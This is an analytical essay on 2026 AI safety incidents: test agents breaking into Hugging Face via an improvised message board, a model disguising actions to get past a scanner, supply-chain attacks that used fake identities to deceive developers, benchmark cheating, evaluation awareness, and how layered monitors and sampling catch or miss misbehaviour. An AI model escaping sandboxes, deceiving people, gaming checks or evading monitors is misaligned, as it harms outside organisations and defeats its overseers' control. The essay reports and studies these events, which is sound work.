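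AISI got a very different result. It built a simulation from an incident in its own testing, in which agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted on the live internet without permission. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

In the simulation, a model faces a hard hacking exercise after its earlier attempts have failed, and it appears to have internet access that nobody mentioned. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) explains that the model often starts from a summary of earlier work, as agents do in long tasks when they run out of room for the full record. This let AISI test a late stage of a task without running the whole task. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nobody was in danger.

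Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that pre-release Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. In these attacks, Astra tampered with outside software that other people build into their own. It invented identities to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that were correct.

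The tests differ in several ways that might explain why the models changed places:

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Off-limits target | A service planted next to the assigned one | Open-source projects on a simulated internet |
| Instructions about the target | None | Unclear at first, then explicit in a second version |
| What the attack takes | Breaking into one easier service | Many steps, including deceiving people |
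| What counts | Any substantial attack | A completed attack |
| Cyber safeguards | Did not block the model | Switched off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Astra's greater skill may account for some of its higher rate in AISI's simulation, since a weaker model could attempt attacks just as often and fail to complete them. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

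In an earlier set of results in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, but in only 2 of 500 when they said it was. Astra seems mostly to have assumed that whatever was not forbidden was allowed, which OpenAI lists as a usual cause of misalignment in its coding agents. This makes the fault easier to manage, since an operator can write clearer instructions. But operators can forbid only what they think of, and OpenAI had designed its own test to show that Astra did not need such instructions.

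Astra often requested permission before attacking, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. OpenAI trains Astra to ask for approval before actions with serious consequences so that a person makes the decision, and that habit apparently carried over to a situation where no human was there to answer. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took that as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

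Evaluation awareness makes both results harder to interpret. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and it sometimes spotted real inaccuracies. If it attacked only because it correctly believed that nothing was real, AISI's figure is weaker evidence of what it would do on the live internet. Even then, it might attack real systems it mistook for simulations, as other companies' models did in earlier incidents. A model might also behave well in OpenAI's test because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found signs of evaluation awareness in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not strong evidence either way.

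The results are compatible if the repair after the Hugging Face incident taught Astra not to cheat on an evaluation but did not teach it a general rule against harming outsiders to finish a job. The repair would then have fixed a fault close to the original and missed a slightly less similar one. AISI concluded that past incidents are a valuable source of tests, but that finding failures "that have not occurred in prior models" remains an urgent and open problem.

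When OpenAI released Astra, the system card included AISI's early results. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the public version has safeguards that AISI had switched off, and AISI agreed that these safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to stress that a test with no failures does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

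### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day AISI published its study, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model sometimes continued without asking the user, and it used outside tools when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

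Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had presented its progress on scope as one of GPT-6 Astra's main improvements, but the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, lost some of that progress. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the newer model had become more capable at complex tasks, and that the company is investigating what caused the regression.

A likely reason is the trade-off Jain described between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up as soon as a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models. Suppose an agent has to update a customer's record and the database refuses it access. A lazy agent reports that the job is impossible, while an overeager one finds an administrator's password and uses it. The user would want the agent to look for another permitted way to make the update and then ask.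 If training mainly rewards finished work, it will favor using the password.

A developer that makes agents more persistent has to teach them restraint again, perhaps more thoroughly than before. This is harder than fixing a jailbreak because, unlike refusing to write ransomware, staying in scope often makes a model worse at its job, at least by any measure that counts only completed tasks.

The fix did not carry over, but OpenAI's ability to detect the fault did. OpenAI found the regression before launch and gave up a planned release because of it, as it had promised to do after GPT-4o. The decision is better evidence of change than the promise was, because in 2025 OpenAI had overruled its testers. However, it had stronger reasons to hold back this time. Eight days earlier, a different model in training had got around its network restrictions, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release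 over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had already stopped much of its work on its most capable models as a result.

By December, OpenAI had released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested an earlier version, which lacked the public safeguards, on a simulated company network. It had expected no model released in 2026 to break into that network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and that users need an additional security review for wider access.

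Those measures limit what people can get the model to do, but do little about the overreach that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. They also have to work better than Sol's ever did. Letting through one harmful request in a thousand does little harm if the model cannot break into the network, but is much more serious if the model gets in every time.

### What later models inherit by accident

A developer's older models also influence its newer ones in unplanned ways. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on examples of ideal responses written by people or by existing models. If an existing model has a bad habit that reviewers don't notice, they will approve examples that contain it, and the new model will learn it. This is a version of Wentworth's worry about ratings, except that the overlooked fault passes from one model to another.

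The GPT-4o update is a similar documented case. No one at OpenAI decided to reward flattery, but ratings from millions of ChatGPT users tilted the model towards it. Earlier deployments had therefore become part of the training of a later version.

Repeated deployment can have this effect even without rating buttons, because people choose which of a model's answers to keep, share and publish, and some of those answers end up in the data for the next model. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering, and people are one and a half times as likely to keep a flattering answer as a plain one. If the next model learns only from the answers that people kept, the odds of a flattering answer go up by half with each generation:

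odds after *n* generations = (1/9) × 1.5^*n*

The share of flattering answers would rise from 10% to about 14% after one generation, 46% after five and 87% after ten. This process works like reinforcement learning with people's choices as the reward, but it happens outside any training run, and nobody has written down or checked the reward. A company that releases models more often goes through more rounds of this process.

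Real training data also includes answers written by people. If people supplied half the data for each generation, and 10% of their answers were flattering, the share of flattering answers would level off at about 16%. A developer could also filter the data if it knew what to look for. So the effect should be most dangerous for faults that users like and developers haven't thought to measure, such as sycophancy in April 2025.

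The same selection can also preserve good behaviour. If people mostly keep code that works and discard the rest, the next model will learn from better code than the last one wrote. Repeated deployment can improve or corrupt a model, depending on how well people can judge what they are keeping.

Tests can also become unreliable when their material appears in a model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that Astra had trained on some of the material. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than Sol on the new version, which showed that its skill was real.

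Tests of good behaviour can also become less reliable for later models. OpenAI, AISI and others have published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents, and models trained later may well read them. A model that has read them might learn that such behaviour is wrong, learn how to do it, or recognise the next test based on the incident. OpenAI suggests treating results in which a model reasons about its graders much like results on a test that the model saw in training. To keep its old tests useful, a developer therefore has to keep some of them private, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

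## Failures that occurred before public release

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* called it the most serious documented loss of control over an AI system so far. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations during tests.

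### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's long-running model was persistent enough to disprove a well-known mathematical conjecture, but it also persisted when rules blocked it. During limited internal use, it posted to GitHub against its instructions. In another case, it saw that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on and tried to obtain them. OpenAI reports that when a scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and continued. It said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

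This openness made the problem easy to diagnose, though Astra's reasoning later proved less revealing.

OpenAI paused access until it had new tests and whole-session monitoring in place. In one replayed case that the new safeguards missed, the model tried for no good reason to get into other employees' machines. It failed, and OpenAI rated the attempt as low severity, though a human employee who tried this would be expected to explain why.

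OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That is partly right, but its own staff discovered the problem through use, so the episode supports a careful internal stage more than a public release.

The internal stage was also less contained than OpenAI intended. Six record-setting benchmark entries built on the unreleased model's GitHub post, and one came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same benchmark. Opus 4.7 read the post, used its method and credited OpenAI's model. This did no harm, but outsiders could have copied something harmful just as easily.

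OpenAI also did not apply the lesson across the whole company. By 20 July, it had been using the new safeguards on this model for several weeks, but it was also running hacking tests without any monitor for misalignment, and agents in those tests attacked Hugging Face.

### The warnings before the attack

On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training was working on a spreadsheet task that needed files from the internet, which the agent wasn't allowed to reach. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept trying and attempted to break out, but failed. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents for it. The next day, agents found notes like this and started leaving their own. By 26 May, some had used the shared information to reach the internet.

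In its technical report, OpenAI describes several chances to stop what followed:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- **5 July:** After the agents' activity had crashed a shared software service, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They repaired the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
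- **17 July:** A day after Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems, OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.
- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to stop the tests. It connected them to Hugging Face the next day.

Some OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet in May and pass messages in June, and the work continued. This is more worrying than what thezvi argued in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, before OpenAI published this report, which was that "OpenAI just didn't look". Barak had conceded that people might explain away the failures they see, and what happened here comes close to that. In fairness, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the message board was or why it mattered, so they may have thought they were dealing with an ordinary security problem.

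OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate independently. But it asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore covers the attack itself, while most of what the public knows about the warnings OpenAI missed comes from OpenAI.

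### Why the agents attacked

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of this within 13 hours. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym. Most already had the right answer, but some had read that the benchmark also checked whether a model had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents kept attacking another company for days with no chance of improving their scores.

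Impossible or very difficult tasks played a large part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems broken.

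Some agents refused to join in. One wrote that the others' actions were "clearly unethical", and another that it should not take part in hacking. But with so many agents, even a low rate of misbehaviour makes it likely that some will take part. If each of 1,200 agents independently refused 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them would refuse is only about 30%. These agents also weren't independent, which testing them one at a time would not have revealed. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

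Public use probably would not have revealed it either. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, which the tests had left out, could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer. The developer may therefore work with a more dangerous version of the model than any customer does. Still, if the model attacked in half of its runs without those protections, a hundredfold reduction would leave about five attacks per thousand runs.

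Missing the warnings also made the model worse. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during training that contributed to the research model. Some of the cheating had earned rewards, so training reinforced it. A fault overlooked in training can grow with every round, whereas one overlooked in a public product stays roughly the same until the next update.

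On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. This model belonged to the same family as Astra, but OpenAI says it was not Astra itself and had different later training.

### The training pauses

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack. Its other main pauses that year were temporary:

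| When | What OpenAI paused | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Internal use of the long-running model | Several weeks before 20 July, with limited access |
| Just after the July attack came to light | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Case by case |
| After the July attack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
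| After the July attack | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | 28 August |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | As each part met the controls |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 1 October |

The slowdown that OpenAI announced on 7 August may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing work on one of its own models over cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The other pauses in the table followed something that had already gone wrong, but OpenAI acted on evidence of what Astra could do, and Astra had played no part in the attack.

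OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting its new security standards caused great cost and delay to its research. It also required monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the attack, it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and major training runs because it considered those the riskiest.

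### What a replay of the attack can show

OpenAI later replayed the recorded attack with its expanded monitoring on. Business Today reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the original incident. OpenAI said its staff would have had time to step in.

OpenAI had spent weeks studying this attack and had used what it learned to get better at detecting the same types of behaviour. It would have been alarming if the monitors had missed it, but the fact that they caught it is little evidence of how well they would detect unfamiliar attacks.

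One success is also very little evidence. At the usual 5% significance level, catching one randomly chosen incident would rule out only detection rates below 5%, and OpenAI did not choose this incident at random. A monitor that flagged everything would also have caught it, so a replay is informative only alongside the monitor's false alarm rate in ordinary work.

The agents in a recording also can't respond to the monitor. Agents that knew about it might have hidden their plans or moved faster. A replay doesn't show how people would respond to an alert, either. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to the right activity, but they let it continue. The company has since changed its rules so that staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule might have prevented more harm than an earlier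 alert would have.

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the replay was OpenAI's own reconstruction, and nobody has published an independent check of it. The company is still studying whether the first layer of its monitoring, which looks for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. It therefore also sends a random 5% of the activity this layer does not flag to a second layer, where another model reviews it.

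Suppose a new kind of misbehaviour always gets past the first layer, and OpenAI samples each agent's session separately. If one agent misbehaves once, the second layer has a 5% chance of sampling the incident. If 60 agents do so, the chance of sampling at least one incident is about 95%. Random sampling is thus a good defence against another case of many agents misbehaving, but a poor one against a single agent that rarely misbehaves. The second layer must also recognise the misbehaviour in the sessions it samples.

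Independent attacks on the monitors are a better test, because outsiders may try things the developer hasn't thought of. РБК-Україна reports in *ШІ може зламати систему зсередини* that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems and found weaknesses.

### The September incident

On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration mistake to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep offline. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents had come 11 days after they regained internet access.

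This is much better evidence than the replay, since the event was real and OpenAI did not know it was coming. It is still a single case, and OpenAI was watching closely for this kind of event after July. The monitors also caught the model only after it had escaped. At two operations a second, an agent could take more than 2,000 actions in 18 minutes, so a quick alert limits the harm but can't replace a secure sandbox. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after July had proved insufficient.

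OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It now says the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. After the July attack, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos had similarly told IT Brew (*OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*) that the right environment for a test like OpenAI's was "completely air-gapped away from the internet".

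Keeping a model off the live internet during training should prevent some accidents, but it also delays part of what the developer needs to learn. The model will first get live access when employees start using it for their work. If it behaves differently on the real internet, the company will find out then, when the model can also reach the company's code and internal messages.

### Anthropic's test incidents

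On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu Agency reported that Mythos 5 had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

OpenAI's agents had to find unknown flaws to get out, while Anthropic's failures happened because it had set up its tests wrongly. Fixing a setup mistake is easier than building a sandbox that can contain a skilled hacker, but Anthropic took at least three months to disclose the earliest incidents. The list also includes Opus 4.7, which was already available to the public. A model's good record in public use is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a test with different tools and safeguards.

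In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it stopped work until it could do it more safely. Unlike halting training, however, halting evaluations means the developer learns less about what its existing models can do.

### The first stage is now inside the company

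In November, OpenAI divided a model's development into three stages. In the research stage, it trains, tests and uses the model in sandboxes. In the internal stage, employees use the model for practical work. In the external stage, people and organisations outside OpenAI get access. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

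OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during research, when it knows least about whether the model is aligned. As the model gets more access, the company depends more on the model's good behaviour and on controls built into the product. This order is sensible because a model can do serious harm long before it goes on sale.

The failures that occurred before public release also weaken the case for early release. To learn some of its most important lessons of 2026, OpenAI needed real tasks, real tools and someone to read the records, but it did not need millions of users.

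Anthropic's strategy of releasing models in tiers also doesn't address failures before release, because vetting customers can't stop a model from misbehaving before it has any. The most important decision may now be whether to move a model out of its sandbox and let employees use it, and customers and the public don't see that decision being made.

Developers of these models did see smaller failures before a disaster, which some critics had doubted would happen. There were many warnings, and some agents wrote out exactly what they were doing. OpenAI still did not stop the attack in time, so visible warnings are less reassuring than optimists had hoped.

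### Who finds out, and when

The public first heard about the July attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July and blamed an autonomous AI system without knowing whose it was. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its own role on 21 July, a day after linking itself to the attack. That was prompt, but if Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, public disclosure would have depended entirely on OpenAI finding the attack and choosing to publish it.

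OpenAI's four embedded assessors should give outsiders a clearer view of the internal stage. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which at least lets readers know that something is missing. thezvi welcomes the programme but notes that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

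In September, OpenAI confirmed an incident involving a German wiki and promised a framework within weeks for disclosing such events. The European code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting some incidents, but not this kind, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the safety of its tests. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had made only 27 public. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety, and says the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major developer has.

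The complaint also cites incidents involving Australian government websites, according to Inc. Russia. The delay in reporting access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows why timing matters. An agency that hears about an intrusion at once can fix the weakness, check its records before it routinely deletes them, and warn people whose details may have leaked. A late report leaves the agency less able to do these things and gives someone with worse intentions more time to find the same way in. Other developers also lose time, because they can't check their own agents for a failure they haven't heard about.

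## Whether there is time to use the lessons

A lesson from one model can help with the next only if the developer learns it in time. OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. GPT-4 then led the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for about a year, and no later model has led for a third as long. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and a model typically held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that pace, the lead would change three or four times while a developer spent six months on safety before a release.

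### How fast lessons and models arrive

The lead changes partly because several companies are competing, so how often one company replaces its own models also matters. Epoch AI's table of release dates shows that OpenAI released four models between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The gaps between successive releases ranged from 28 to 98 days, with a median of 49. Anthropic left 73, 70 and 42 days between its Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8, then released Fable 5 after another 12.

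Some lessons arrive fast enough for this schedule and others don't:

| What happened | How long it took |
|---|---|
| Users exposed GPT-4o's flattery | 2 days |
| Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier after the US order | Just under 3 weeks |
| OpenAI compared its GPT-5.4 forecasts with real use | Nearly 7 weeks after the release |
| OpenAI stopped its hacking tests after agents first reached the internet without permission | Nearly 8 weeks |
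| OpenAI worked on GPT-4's safety before release | Over 6 months |
| OpenAI's partners studied GPT-2 during its staged release | 9 months, with one survey unfinished |

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how tight the timing can be. Williams and colleagues looked at the results on 21 April 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. They learned how well their method had worked on GPT-5.4 too late to change much about GPT-5.5's launch.

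Suppose a lesson takes *L* weeks to learn after a release, and the developer releases a new model every *R* weeks. Some fixes also have to go into a model *T* weeks before its release. About (*L* + *T*) / *R* later models, rounded down, will come out without the fix. If a lesson takes seven weeks, a new classifier can be ready for the next model or the one after. But if the fix has to go into training eight weeks before release, two models will come out without it. If a lesson takes 26 weeks, three models will come out without the fix even if the developer can apply it instantly.

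Counting models exaggerates the problem, though. If OpenAI had skipped the four models between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a lesson that took six months to learn from GPT-5 would not have been available for GPT-5.5 any sooner. The problem depends on how much more dangerous models become while the developer is still learning, and frequent small releases don't necessarily make that worse. They do put more pressure on testers, who have to start again every few weeks.

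*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. To keep up, the company automated some of its evaluations, and it kept slower expert studies to check that the automated ones measured the right things. Automation works well for checking whether an old fault has come back, but it saves less time when nobody knows what the fault is, as with the agents' message board in May 2026, which OpenAI's staff saw but did not understand.

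### The race argument

Critics of early release say that it uses up the time developers need, because each release pushes rivals to move faster. Their usual example is Google, which had been cautious about releasing its own chatbots. After OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, Google treated it as an urgent threat to its search business and announced a competitor, Bard, about ten weeks later. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot the same week as Google's announcement, despite the complaint from India.

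Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it, in part because it did not want to speed up the AI race. By the time Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, other companies had already started the race.

People who favour release argue that withholding a model only gives the lead to a less careful company. Anthropic's experience shows that one company can't prevent a race by itself, but Google's reaction suggests that a release can speed one up, as critics of release argue. Each company may be better off releasing its model whatever the others do, even though they would all have more time if they all waited.

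A developer also loses less by giving up the lead when nobody keeps it for long. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Fable 5 nine weeks later. Fable 5 scored 161.0 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's best model at the time, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.3, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Anthropic may have lost some customers by waiting, but it had not fallen behind. It had kept developing models in the meantime, so withholding Mythos Preview delayed public access more than it slowed the race.

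Competition with China is the most common reason for doubting that American companies have time to wait. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If that holds, American companies could all spend another month on safety without losing their lead, though a pause of a year would probably be too long. Early releases would also shrink the lead if Chinese developers learned a lot from them.

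In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier AI development to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate on the pace of progress and work towards global cooperation. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, but Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators, which it could do alone. OpenAI made the same commitment, and its training pauses that autumn also gave it time to make repairs. Neither company could slow the others down by taking these steps.

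### What OpenAI may do if a rival is less careful

Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it rigorously confirms that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

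The reasoning resembles that behind Anthropic's scale for grading jailbreaks, and it is sensible for one company. But if several companies use it at once, the least careful company could lower everyone's standards. Suppose a rival's unguarded model leads to 1,000 attacks a year, and OpenAI expects that loosening a safeguard would add 20. OpenAI could truthfully say that the overall risk had barely changed. If five companies did this, they would add 100 attacks a year, although each would add only 2% to the rival's total.

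The clause also applies to the dangers that leave the least time for learning. OpenAI tracks a risk under the framework only if, among other things, the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. A developer can loosen a spam filter and tighten it again when complaints come in, but it can't wait for harm before correcting a filter for biological weapons. The requirement to announce any adjustment therefore matters because it gives outsiders a chance to object before something goes wrong.

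### The adaptation buffer

Governments need time as well as developers. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first models with a dangerous ability and the point when such models are widely available. During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner thinks governments should focus on using the buffer well, because they can't keep the ability from criminals indefinitely.

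Her reason is that reproducing a given level of ability gets cheaper once somebody has reached it. The best models may need more and more computing power, but a model good enough to help a novice hack a power grid will need less each year. She writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a powerful gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government trying to control access would have to watch a growing number of people and would become less successful over time.

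Toner suggests preparations that need not involve AI, such as teaching critical infrastructure operators about likely attacks, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and planning for recovery after a major cyberattack. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had recommended a similar approach, adaptation, as a complement to limits on development and access. They defined it as reducing the harm expected from an AI ability that has already spread to a given extent.

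Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of an ability, for example by holding back open weights for months or years. They can also forecast the ability sooner. If a developer can tell three months in advance that its next model will be skilled at hacking, and comparable open models follow five months after that model, defenders have eight months to prepare instead of five. Early releases help lengthen the buffer this way only if they improve the forecasts, and Pachocki's account of abilities that OpenAI could not predict shows how difficult that is.

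Epoch AI's comparison with China gives a rough idea of how long the buffer is, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. It found an average gap of seven months and a minimum of four. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 152.7 on the index in June 2026, slightly less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored in November 2025. That is also a lag of about seven months, although the scores are too uncertain to give an exact figure. Open models may catch up faster or more slowly in hacking than in other skills.

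If counted from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, a buffer of four to seven months would have ended between early August and early November. Anthropic expected competitors to need 6 to 12 months.

Toner warns that even a well-used buffer may not be enough. Several new dangers could arrive at once, or somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse, so it does not answer Yudkowsky's. She is much less confident that adaptation would help with an AI takeover, because people have long experience of adapting when criminals get better tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

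### What Glasswing fixed in its first seven months

Project Glasswing is the best test so far of what defenders can do with a head start, since Anthropic created it to give them one. Its public results cover only open-source software, where Anthropic searches for flaws itself and reports them to the maintainers.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the early figures for a security mailing list. The November figures come from the same dashboard (Anthropic (2026) counts flaws found by all its Claude models, not just Mythos):

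| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Almost seven months after the launch, at the long end of the estimated buffer, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to get through the remaining reports, even if no new ones arrived, and users would still have to install the patches to be protected.

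Reporting and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of them. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these to maintainers, and said it lacked the capacity to report many of the confirmed flaws that remained. In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, but some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Many maintainers are volunteers, and an AI can find flaws in their software much faster than they can fix them in their spare time.

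VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher account. It counts only 217 flaws fixed by maintainers, just 15 of them since early September. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, explains why this count is lower than the figure of 629. VulnCheck counted flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the larger figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The larger figure is the fairer measure of what defenders have achieved. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

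Its other criticisms are stronger. VulnCheck had warned that other people would find the flaws waiting in Anthropic's queue, and by November more than 1,600 entries in the ledger were duplicates, up from two in September. If another defender found a flaw first, little harm was done, but an attacker could have found it too. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic that have a public identifier, VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have exploited so far. This is mildly reassuring, but the count excludes the thousands of flaws that nobody has published yet.

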